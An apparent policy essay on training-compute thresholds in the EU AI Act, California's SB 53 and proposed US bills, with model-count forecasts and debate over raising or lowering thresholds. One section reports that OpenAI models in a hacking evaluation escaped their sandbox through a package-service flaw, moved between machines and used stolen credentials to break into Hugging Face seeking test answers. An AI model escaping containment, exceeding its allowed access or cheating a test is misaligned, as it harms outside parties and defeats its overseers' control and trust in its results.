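| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Apertus 70B, first version | 6.7 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The last column is hypothetical for these models because their developers have published enough to estimate the training compute. If Apertus's developers had kept their figures secret, a modifier would have reached the limit with about a 67th of the compute it takes now.

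A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on all the extra duties, including notification. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were large enough to meet the criterion. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original company's online service, whether the customer counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights.

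SB 53 contains no such fraction. Its total includes the original training run and the modifications that "the developer" makes to an earlier model. This leaves it unclear whether a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model has to count the original run as its own.

The EU's one-third criterion also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using a further 2 × 10^24. If the first company had done all the training, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have required it to notify the Commission. But the second company used only 22% of the original compute, so it does not become a provider under the indicative criterion, and the first company's own model remains below the threshold. Neither company would have to notify the Commission unless the modification significantly changed the model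 in some other way.

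## Which models are above the thresholds today, and which are below?

Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, including at least two above 10^26. In a forecast from that spring, the totals rise to about 77 models above 10^25 and about 24 above 10^26 by the end of 2026. The forecast for 10^26 may be too high, because Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some of its most capable, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

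### Disclosed figures and outside estimates

Meta, DeepSeek and the Apertus team publish parameter and token counts, so anyone can work out whether their models are above the thresholds. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI don't publish these figures, so their models can only be classified using estimates.

| Model | Training compute | Basis | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | published inputs | 10^23 |
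| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | published inputs | 10^23 |
| Apertus 70B, 2026 version | 7.8 × 10^24 | published inputs | 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24, pre-training only | published inputs | 10^23, possibly 10^25 |
| GPT-4 | 2.2 × 10^25 | leak | 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | published inputs | 10^25 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's estimate | 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's estimate | 10^25 |
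| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 each | Epoch AI's estimate | 10^26 |

xAI's two Grok models are the only ones in the table above 10^26 FLOP, and both figures are outside estimates. Even if the true values were a third of these estimates, at 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, both models would still be above the American threshold.

In April 2025, Epoch AI knew of about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The EU's rules don't cover all of them, because some are available only in other jurisdictions, such as China. It is also unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose models. The count leaves out modified versions of existing models, although a company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too.

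### A forecast to 2028

Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold. They start with the total compute the world will use to train and run AI, then divide it among models.

For the growth of that total they had two sources. Training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models grew 6.3 times a year from 2017 to 2023, while a forecast by Romeo Dean expects AI computation to grow 3.4 times a year. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective:

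(6.3 + 3 × 3.4) / 4 ≈ 4.1 times a year.

They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They draw the largest model's share of each year's training compute at random, mostly between 5% and 50%. GPT-3's share was 46% in 2020. They divide the rest according to a pattern from past years, in which models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the compute, models in the next tenfold band about 9%, and so on.

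The figures for 2023 show how this turns into a number of models. All the notable models of that year took 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP together, and the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, took 5 × 10^25. The top band, from 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, therefore gets about 1.22 × 10^26. If the average model in this band took 1.5 × 10^25, there would be about eight of them. Epoch AI's database has 11. The actual simulation draws models of different sizes until the compute in a band runs out, and Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times to get a range. The table gives the median, with the 90% range in brackets:

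| By the end of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of models above each threshold rises because the largest training runs keep growing while the thresholds stay fixed. The forecast number of new models trained with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute hardly changes, with a median of 14 to 16 a year.

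Kumar and Manning checked their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the predicted range. This was a lenient test, because they had set the method's parameters with data from the same years. For the end of 2024, they estimated 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI found 24. But they had entered the size of the largest model, GPT-4o, by hand, which also guaranteed that no model in their estimate would exceed 10^26 FLOP.

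The first months of 2025 are a fairer test of the forecast. Epoch AI's count of models above 10^25 rose from 24 to 30 by mid-April. Six models in 15 weeks is a rate of 21 a year, and at that rate the count would have reached the median forecast of 45 by December. The two models above 10^26 in April also fit the forecast of 3 to 11 by the end of the year. The June count, "over 30", is too vague to test the forecast further.

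Epoch AI's database includes only notable models, so Kumar and Manning think their medians are low. The missing models should matter little at 10^25 FLOP, because any model that cost more than $1 million to train counts as notable, and renting the chips for a run of that size costs about $14 million. A more serious problem is that some developers don't disclose how much compute they used, so the database's accuracy depends on estimates.

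### Anthropic's disclosure

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said these included some models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, that some took much less, and that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic needs. A second IT之家 report, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, credits the same figure to Jared Kaplan, another co-founder. Kaplan and McCandlish were also the first two names on the 2020 scaling-law paper. The news agency 财联社 attributes the figure to the company in *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026).

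McCandlish gave no totals for individual models. He clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The figure is therefore comparable with the total in California's law. It is unclear whether it also includes the computation for generating training data, which the EU counts.

Some of these models are probably above 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects that this threshold would cover more Claude models and might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

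Outsiders can't verify the statement, and Anthropic benefits from looking efficient. But the statement also gave competitors useful information, as McCandlish acknowledged. It also supports a rule that would bind Anthropic more tightly, which makes the figure less likely to be false.

The disclosure shows how far off outside estimates can be. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind on LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens:

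6 × 650 × 10^9 × 78 × 10^12 ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

After McCandlish's statement, Nesov lowered his guess to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens:

6 × 450 × 10^9 × 27 × 10^12 ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The new total is about a quarter of the old one, so such a model could use another 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in post-training before reaching the 10^26 threshold. Nesov now thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably all below that threshold, and possibly Opus 5 as well. His earlier estimate would have put all four of those Opus 4 versions above it.

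Four models is a large number relative to the forecast of 24 for the end of 2026. If other developers have also used less compute than outsiders assume, the true count above 10^26 is more likely to be in the lower half of the 12–38 range. But Anthropic considers itself more efficient than its competitors, so its models may not be typical.

Anthropic doesn't have to publish the transparency report that California requires for each new frontier model if a Claude model is below 10^26 FLOP, but it remains a frontier developer if any of its other models is above the threshold. The statement covers only "most" models, so some may be above it. Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with higher totals for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and he thinks Opus 5.5 was probably above 10^26 too.

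### Are the leading models at 10^27?

Four days before the disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, gave a much higher figure for the leading frontier models, roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He was objecting to proposals for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which he said was about 100 times below that level. The article doesn't name the models or give a source for the figure.

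McCandlish and Sacks could both be right if Sacks meant only the one or two largest models. But his figure is twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and more than ten times the compute of the Claude models that McCandlish said had advanced the frontier. Nesov assumes about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5, and guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger model whose pre-training Anthropic has postponed until January 2027. Kumar and Manning forecast that between zero and five models will pass 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. So 10^27 FLOP seems closer to the compute of the next training runs than to that of the leading models now in use.

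Such a run is possible with today's hardware. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier for H100 chips, 10^27 FLOP would take about 700 million chip-hours and cost $1.4 billion at $2 per chip-hour. With 200,000 chips, the run would take 146 days.

### Why a better model can need less compute

Until 2024, one could guess a model's rank from its training compute, but GPT-5 did not fit this pattern. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5, the better model, that summer. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

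*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, gives two reasons for the absence of very large models. One was a shortage of chips. Each earlier GPT model had taken about 100 times as much compute as the one before, so by that pattern GPT-5 would have needed at least 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that the run would have occupied about half of them for three months. Even three months would have been optimistic, because 250,000 chips would have needed 52% utilisation to finish in 90 days if they were all H100s running in 16-bit arithmetic. OpenAI also needed chips to answer users and run experiments.

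The other reason was that OpenAI had found cheaper ways to improve its models, above all reinforcement learning. This starts from a pre-trained model and leaves its pre-training loss unchanged, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains. To show the effect, he set the pre-training losses of several models against their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. IT之家 lists the values for four OpenAI models:

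| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 predict text no better than GPT-4o, but they score 15 to 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three but scores below both reasoning models. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predict text almost equally well, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

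OpenAI's loss figures also support Epoch AI's conclusion about GPT-5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the company's chart as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. GPT-5 has a higher loss than GPT-4.5, though its loss would normally be lower if OpenAI had used more compute to pre-train it. This isn't proof, because heavy overtraining of a smaller model could also explain the higher loss. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for the new tokeniser introduced with GPT-4o. That would distort the comparison with GPT-4, but probably not the one between GPT-4.5 and the GPT-5 models.

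Reinforcement learning also uses compute, and the legal totals include it, so some of the missing compute may just have moved from pre-training to post-training. That can't be the whole explanation for Claude, since McCandlish's figure covers both stages. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch AI's public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. This timing suggests that the new methods mattered a great deal.

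Pre-training itself has also become more efficient. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Eight months corresponds to a gain of almost three times a year. At exactly three times a year, what once took 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

two years later. A developer could then match a model that was above the American threshold with one that barely exceeds the EU's. The uncertainty in the halving time makes a large difference to this result:

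| Compute halves every | Gain per year | What took 10^26 takes, after two years | Time until it takes 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^24 | 17 months |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10^25 | 47 months |

After two years, the newer model would fall below both thresholds at the fast end, but would still be at three times the EU's threshold at the slow end. The estimate covers only text prediction, not what reinforcement learning adds afterwards.

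Efficiency can also improve in jumps. Nesov guesses that new pre-training methods alone cut the compute needed for a given quality by a factor of about three in 2026. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a model of the same quality would need only about 10^26 with those methods. McCandlish also attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and he expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much.

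Developers may still be scaling up. OpenAI's pre-training loss fell steeply in 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company puts GPT-4 at about 0.91 and says that its models are now below 0.8. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the faster fall mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. The company's post doesn't specify how much each contributed, so we can't infer from the lower losses how many OpenAI models are above 10^26 FLOP.

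### Did the 10^26 threshold exempt the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and data. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold alone. But California's SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report the attack even if the models had been far above the threshold.

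KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models could reach the outside world only through a service that fetches software packages. They found an unknown flaw in it, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

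According to KQED, SB 53 requires developers to report an incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and the attack did none of these. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. Either provision alone would have exempted the incident from reporting.

The compute threshold may have been another reason. OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released, but it keeps their training compute secret. If all of them were below 10^26 FLOP, they weren't frontier models under the law.

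California has since proposed to close the reporting gap. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the governor's office, presents a report of 18 November 2026 that a state agency wrote with advice from four outside experts. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, it recommends that developers report more kinds of safety incidents, and do so within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The report also recommends making them disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, which a single model's training total doesn't show.

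McCandlish's objection would carry more weight if the legislature widened the definition of an incident but kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold for frontier models. A developer whose model was trained with 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, Nesov's new guess for Opus 4, could still keep a similar break-in secret.

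## Should the thresholds be raised, lowered or replaced?

The right level depends on what a threshold is for, and a fixed number won't stay right for long. A threshold meant to cover only the largest models has to rise as training runs grow, while one meant to cover every model above a given level of capability has to fall as training becomes more efficient.

Training compute is still the most practical first filter, because developers can calculate it before they train. On present evidence, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with an exemption for smaller companies is better than one of 10^26, which would miss some of the most capable models of 2026.

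### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI give the fullest defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). A regulator has to choose which models to examine before anyone can test them, and developers can estimate compute at that stage. Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can check the figure without learning how the model works. Developers would find it hard to evade a threshold by using less compute, since that usually produces a less capable model. And because more compute costs more money, the thresholds mostly exempt small developers.

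Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would therefore use a threshold to let regulators know which models are coming and to make companies study the risks of those models. The safeguards a model needs should depend on test results. A regulator could require some precautions as soon as a model crosses the threshold, but should be able to lift them if they prove unnecessary.

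Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in 2024. She considered the link between compute and risk unstable, so a threshold may soon be obsolete. Much of what has happened since supports her. OpenAI's o1 far outscored GPT-4o with about the same pre-training loss, and GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than the weaker GPT-4.5. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. By those estimates, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

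Their advice on measurement also soon became outdated. In 2024 they recommended counting pre-training compute alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting later training as well. They also found that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, and said they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

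Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the function of the thresholds, which is to select models for scrutiny. If a model above the threshold turns out to be harmless, the downside is an unnecessary examination. This reply works for harmless models above the threshold, but not for dangerous ones below it, which nobody has to examine. Heim and Koessler concede that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they rely partly on other laws to deal with such models.

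The answer also fits some laws better than others. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must reduce risks and secure the model, even while contesting its classification. Heim and Koessler still consider the Act mostly consistent with their approach, since how much a provider must do to reduce risks depends largely on the results of its assessment.

### Why the right level keeps moving

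The training compute of leading models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler, so a threshold meant to cover only those models would have to rise at the same rate. But by Epoch AI's central estimate, the compute needed for a given quality of text prediction halves every eight months, so a threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability would have to fall at that rate.

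The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Starting from 10^25 FLOP at that date, the two aims lead to very different numbers:

| Date | To follow the largest runs | To follow a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| August 2025 | 4 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| August 2026 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| August 2027 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^23 |

After two years they are 128-fold apart. At 200 tokens per parameter, the first threshold for August 2026 corresponds to a dense model with 365 billion parameters and the second to one with 32 billion. (Both rates are uncertain, and the second leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, which would push the fixed-capability threshold lower still.)

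Legislators have mostly discussed tenfold changes. Such a change moves the size of the model that just reaches the threshold by a factor of about 3.2 at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, or by ten at a fixed number of tokens. And if the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year, they make up for a tenfold increase in the threshold in

log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.66 years,

or about 20 months.

Efficiency gains can justify either lowering or raising a threshold. Heim and Koessler give them as a reason to lower it, because the same compute produces a more capable model. But efficiency gains and cheaper chips also allow smaller companies to train models above a fixed threshold. That makes the rules more burdensome and oversight more expensive, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler would also raise a threshold if experience showed that the models just above it were fairly safe, or if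 society became better at coping with attacks and failures.

### Raising the EU threshold to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against tracking a fixed level of capability, because that becomes harder as algorithms improve. For selecting 10 to 20 models, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is too low. Kumar and Manning forecast that 77 models will exceed it by the end of 2026, about four to eight times the recommended number. They forecast that 24 will exceed 10^26 FLOP, which is close to the recommended range.

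The Act's wording also supports a higher threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 is no longer among them. Article 51(3) allows the threshold to be updated as technology changes. Raising it to 10^26 would remove the presumption of systemic risk from GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B, if the estimates of their training compute are right. Regulators could then spend their time on newer systems.

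Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026 weakens the case for a threshold of 10^26. Most of the Claude models released that year took less compute than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The threshold would therefore exclude some of the models that Erben and colleagues most want to select, while covering less capable models that took more compute to train. The Commission would have to designate the excluded models individually.

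The workload at 10^25 may also be smaller than one would expect from the number of models, because a few companies account for many of the 77 and a company can use much the same methods and documents for all its models. Providers of outdated models can ask the Commission to lift the presumption, though each request takes work for both the provider and the Commission. A rule that released older models from some duties after several years of wide use would deal with them more directly than a higher threshold, which would also exempt new models.

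Jaime Sevilla, one of the study's four authors, directs Epoch AI, whose database underlies many of the counts in this debate. Companies with models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, such as Meta and Anthropic, would gain most directly from a higher EU threshold.

### Lowering the American threshold to 10^25

Anthropic (2026) proposed the opposite change for the United States in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The rules would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either has more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

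Covered developers would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. They would publish a safety framework, a report with each major release and a general risk report every six months. They would also regularly engage an independent evaluator. A government agency would review the criteria for coverage at least once a year.

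The compute threshold would do little to limit the number of companies covered, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can afford even a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which costs about $140 million. The lower threshold matters more for a company that could pay for 10^26 FLOP but no longer needs that much. Anthropic itself seems to be in this position with most of its recent models.

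David Sacks objected on 30 November 2026 that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller firms and independent developers. According to EconoTimes, he argued that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily and would gain an advantage over their rivals. He also thought rules meant for advanced systems would apply to developers of less capable ones.

The financial conditions answer most of the first objection. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending would be exempt however much compute it used, and so would a university or an independent developer with a modest budget. Small firms could still bear some costs indirectly. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), advises businesses that depend on AI tools to discuss testing and incident reporting with their suppliers, because it expects such requirements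 to shape future contracts. The exemption could also cover fewer developers if the agency lowered the financial limits after its yearly review.

Sacks's other point is stronger. A company with $600 million in AI revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be covered even if that model were far behind the leading ones. Whether this is excessive depends on how much the tests and reports cost, and EconoTimes' account of his argument gives no figure. The burden would at least be small relative to the company's size.

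His objection applies more clearly to California's recommendations of November 2026. The governor wants the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and to require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Unless the legislature adds exemptions, small companies would also bear those costs.

Both sides have money at stake, though that doesn't show that either argument is wrong. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in start-ups, and start-ups would benefit from lighter rules. Anthropic would have to follow the rules it proposes, and McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of its competitors. But common rules would also oblige those competitors to pay for testing and reporting that Anthropic may do anyway. The company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones'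 *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). It also went public late in the year, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*, so it now has public shareholders to consider.

### What the bills in Congress would add

In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill based on its framework. The draft is private. Baker Botts uses the framework to describe the bill's scope, saying it would cover developers that train very large models and meet one of the financial conditions. If the bill uses the framework's definition, it would tighten the rules for large companies and could loosen them for some small ones.

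A start-up with no revenue might spend $300 million a year on research and train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. California's current law would require it to report on its model and on critical safety incidents, but Anthropic's definition would exempt it because it meets neither financial condition. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If it overrode California's, the start-up could have none of these duties, even though its model is above both thresholds. Congress could avoid this by leaving state rules in place for developers that the federal law doesn't cover.

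The draft's second threshold is based on harm instead of compute. The government could block a model only if it threatened a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe on the scale used in California's SB 53, which is more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order to block the model, and no other part of the government could suspend one.

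This follows Heim and Koessler's recommendation to use compute to decide who must test a model, and evidence about the model to decide what happens to it. Mother Jones objects that the limit for intervention is too high, because the government could not act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that enabled large-scale fraud. Lowering the compute threshold would not fix this, because it would only make companies test more models.

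Anthropic has a particular interest in limiting who can stop a model, because US export controls forced it to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Its draft would leave the decision to stop a model to a court.

The FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Three senators, including Majority Leader John Thune, have drafted a third proposal. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports.

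### Thresholds that follow the largest runs

A law could define the threshold as a share of the largest known training run, rather than as a fixed number that has to be changed every few years. A share of one tenth would fit the target of Erben and colleagues, since Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. If the largest run is Grok 4's, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. That would exclude Llama 3.1 405B but include Opus 4, if Nesov's latest guess of 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP is right.

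If a competitor trained a much larger model with 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10^26, and the rules would no longer cover the Opus model, although the model itself hadn't changed. Developers also couldn't tell in advance whether a planned model would be covered, because that would depend on rivals' secret plans. A regulator could reduce both problems by setting the threshold once a year and continuing to cover any model that had already been above it.

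The regulator would also have to know how large the largest run was. Public estimates are too unreliable, as the guesses for Opus 4 show. The European Commission is in a better position, since providers have to notify it of the compute used for models above 10^25 FLOP. The American states would need to require similar reports.

SB 53 already directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law every year (Governor of California, 2025). The California Legislature's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have gone further by having a state agency set the compute threshold for fine-tuned models from 2027. If the agency missed the deadline, the old definition would have remained in force. An agency can respond faster than a legislature, but a small technical decision by the agency could put many companies under new duties without a legislative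 vote.

### Revenue and spending tests

Tests based on a company's size avoid most of the difficulties of counting FLOP. Accountants can verify revenue and spending, and it makes no difference whether a model is dense or a mixture of experts, or how much of its training data another model generated. A developer also can't escape such a test by finding a more efficient training method.

SB 1047 added a cost test to its compute threshold. A covered model had to cost more than $100 million to train as well as exceed 10^26 operations. A separate rule covered fine-tuned versions only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million at market prices. With an H100 at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP and $100 million about 7 × 10^25.

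A fixed cost threshold allows more compute as computing gets cheaper. If the hourly price fell to $1, $100 million would buy 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^26 would cost only $70 million and would no longer meet the cost condition, although the model would be just as capable. This spares smaller developers, but it also exempts dangerous models once they become cheap to train, which is when more people can train them.

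A revenue threshold can miss a well-funded developer that trains a leading model before it has sold anything. Anthropic's alternative condition, $1 billion in research spending, would catch the richest of these companies. Anthropic's two conditions would also require definitions of AI revenue and AI research, which are not obvious for a search or advertising business that uses language models throughout.

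A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses broader criteria for companies. These include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million in yearly AI research spending, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training compute above 10^26 FLOP. A commission could adjust the compute threshold. A separate requirement concerns the capabilities of the company's systems.

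Company tests don't measure what a model can do. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53, reproduced by AGORA, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Company tests are therefore best used to decide which companies can afford heavy duties, but used alone they would exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

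### Capability tests

A law could apply directly to models that can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. Heim and Koessler agree that capability is a better proxy for risk than compute, but it is much harder to measure, and impossible to measure before training. Someone also has to decide which developers must test their models. Testing every model would burden thousands of small projects, and testing only those already known to be dangerous would come too late. Even a capability-based law therefore needs a first filter that is easy to apply, and compute can serve as one.

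A possible compromise is "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. If efficiency doubles every eight months, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP with 2024 algorithms. But Epoch AI estimates that the doubling time is between 5 and 14 months, so the equivalent could be between 3.3 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The same run could fall above or below a 10^26 threshold, which makes effective compute too imprecise for a legal test.

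The Trump administration's executive order of June 2026 sets no numerical threshold and leaves the choice of models to the judgement of the director of the National Security Agency. This lets the government respond quickly to new evidence and include a model trained with unusually little compute. But the White House has not published its framework for evaluating frontier capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #79*). Without it, a developer can't work out in advance whether its model will be covered, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats competitors alike. The government may be justified in keeping the details of a weapons test secret, but it could still publish its general criteria for selecting models.

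The scheme is also voluntary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory testing for the risks in his company's framework, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic also suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

### Designation below the threshold

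Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act lets the Commission designate models below 10^25 FLOP. This is the most direct legal answer to Hooker's objection, because it covers efficient models that the compute threshold misses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, would be an obvious candidate if its capabilities matched those of the leading models.

The Commission has sought advice on how to make such decisions. The study by Erben and colleagues is one of six in a collection by outside experts. Others deal with identifying high-impact capabilities and with a model's reach, or how widely people use it. Reach matters because a fault in a model with millions of users can do widespread harm even if the model isn't especially capable.

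Designation works best for models that are already well known. A provider that stays below 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to notify the Commission, so officials may not learn what a model can do until after its release. If the weights are public by then, the Commission can impose duties on the provider but can't recall copies already downloaded. Designation also requires staff to test many models below the threshold or follow others' tests. If the EU raises the threshold, it will depend more on this testing.

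### Counting the compute spent on use

All the thresholds in force are based on training compute, but a model can also do better if it computes for longer when answering. A model with 280 billion active parameters, the leaked figure for GPT-4, uses about 5.6 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes. With the same training compute, it could use 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP on a 500-token answer or 5.6 × 10^17 FLOP, 2,000 times as much, on a million tokens of reasoning about a hard problem.

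The total compute used to run a model would be a poor measure of danger. If 100 million people each generated 6,000 tokens a day, the model would pass 10^25 FLOP in about a month, even if every request were harmless. A group that used it for 1,000 long attempts at a cyberattack would need only 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP. The total mainly reflects popularity, which a regulator could measure more easily by counting users. Heim and Koessler suggest combining the number of users with training compute to catch the most widely used models, though nobody knows that number before release.

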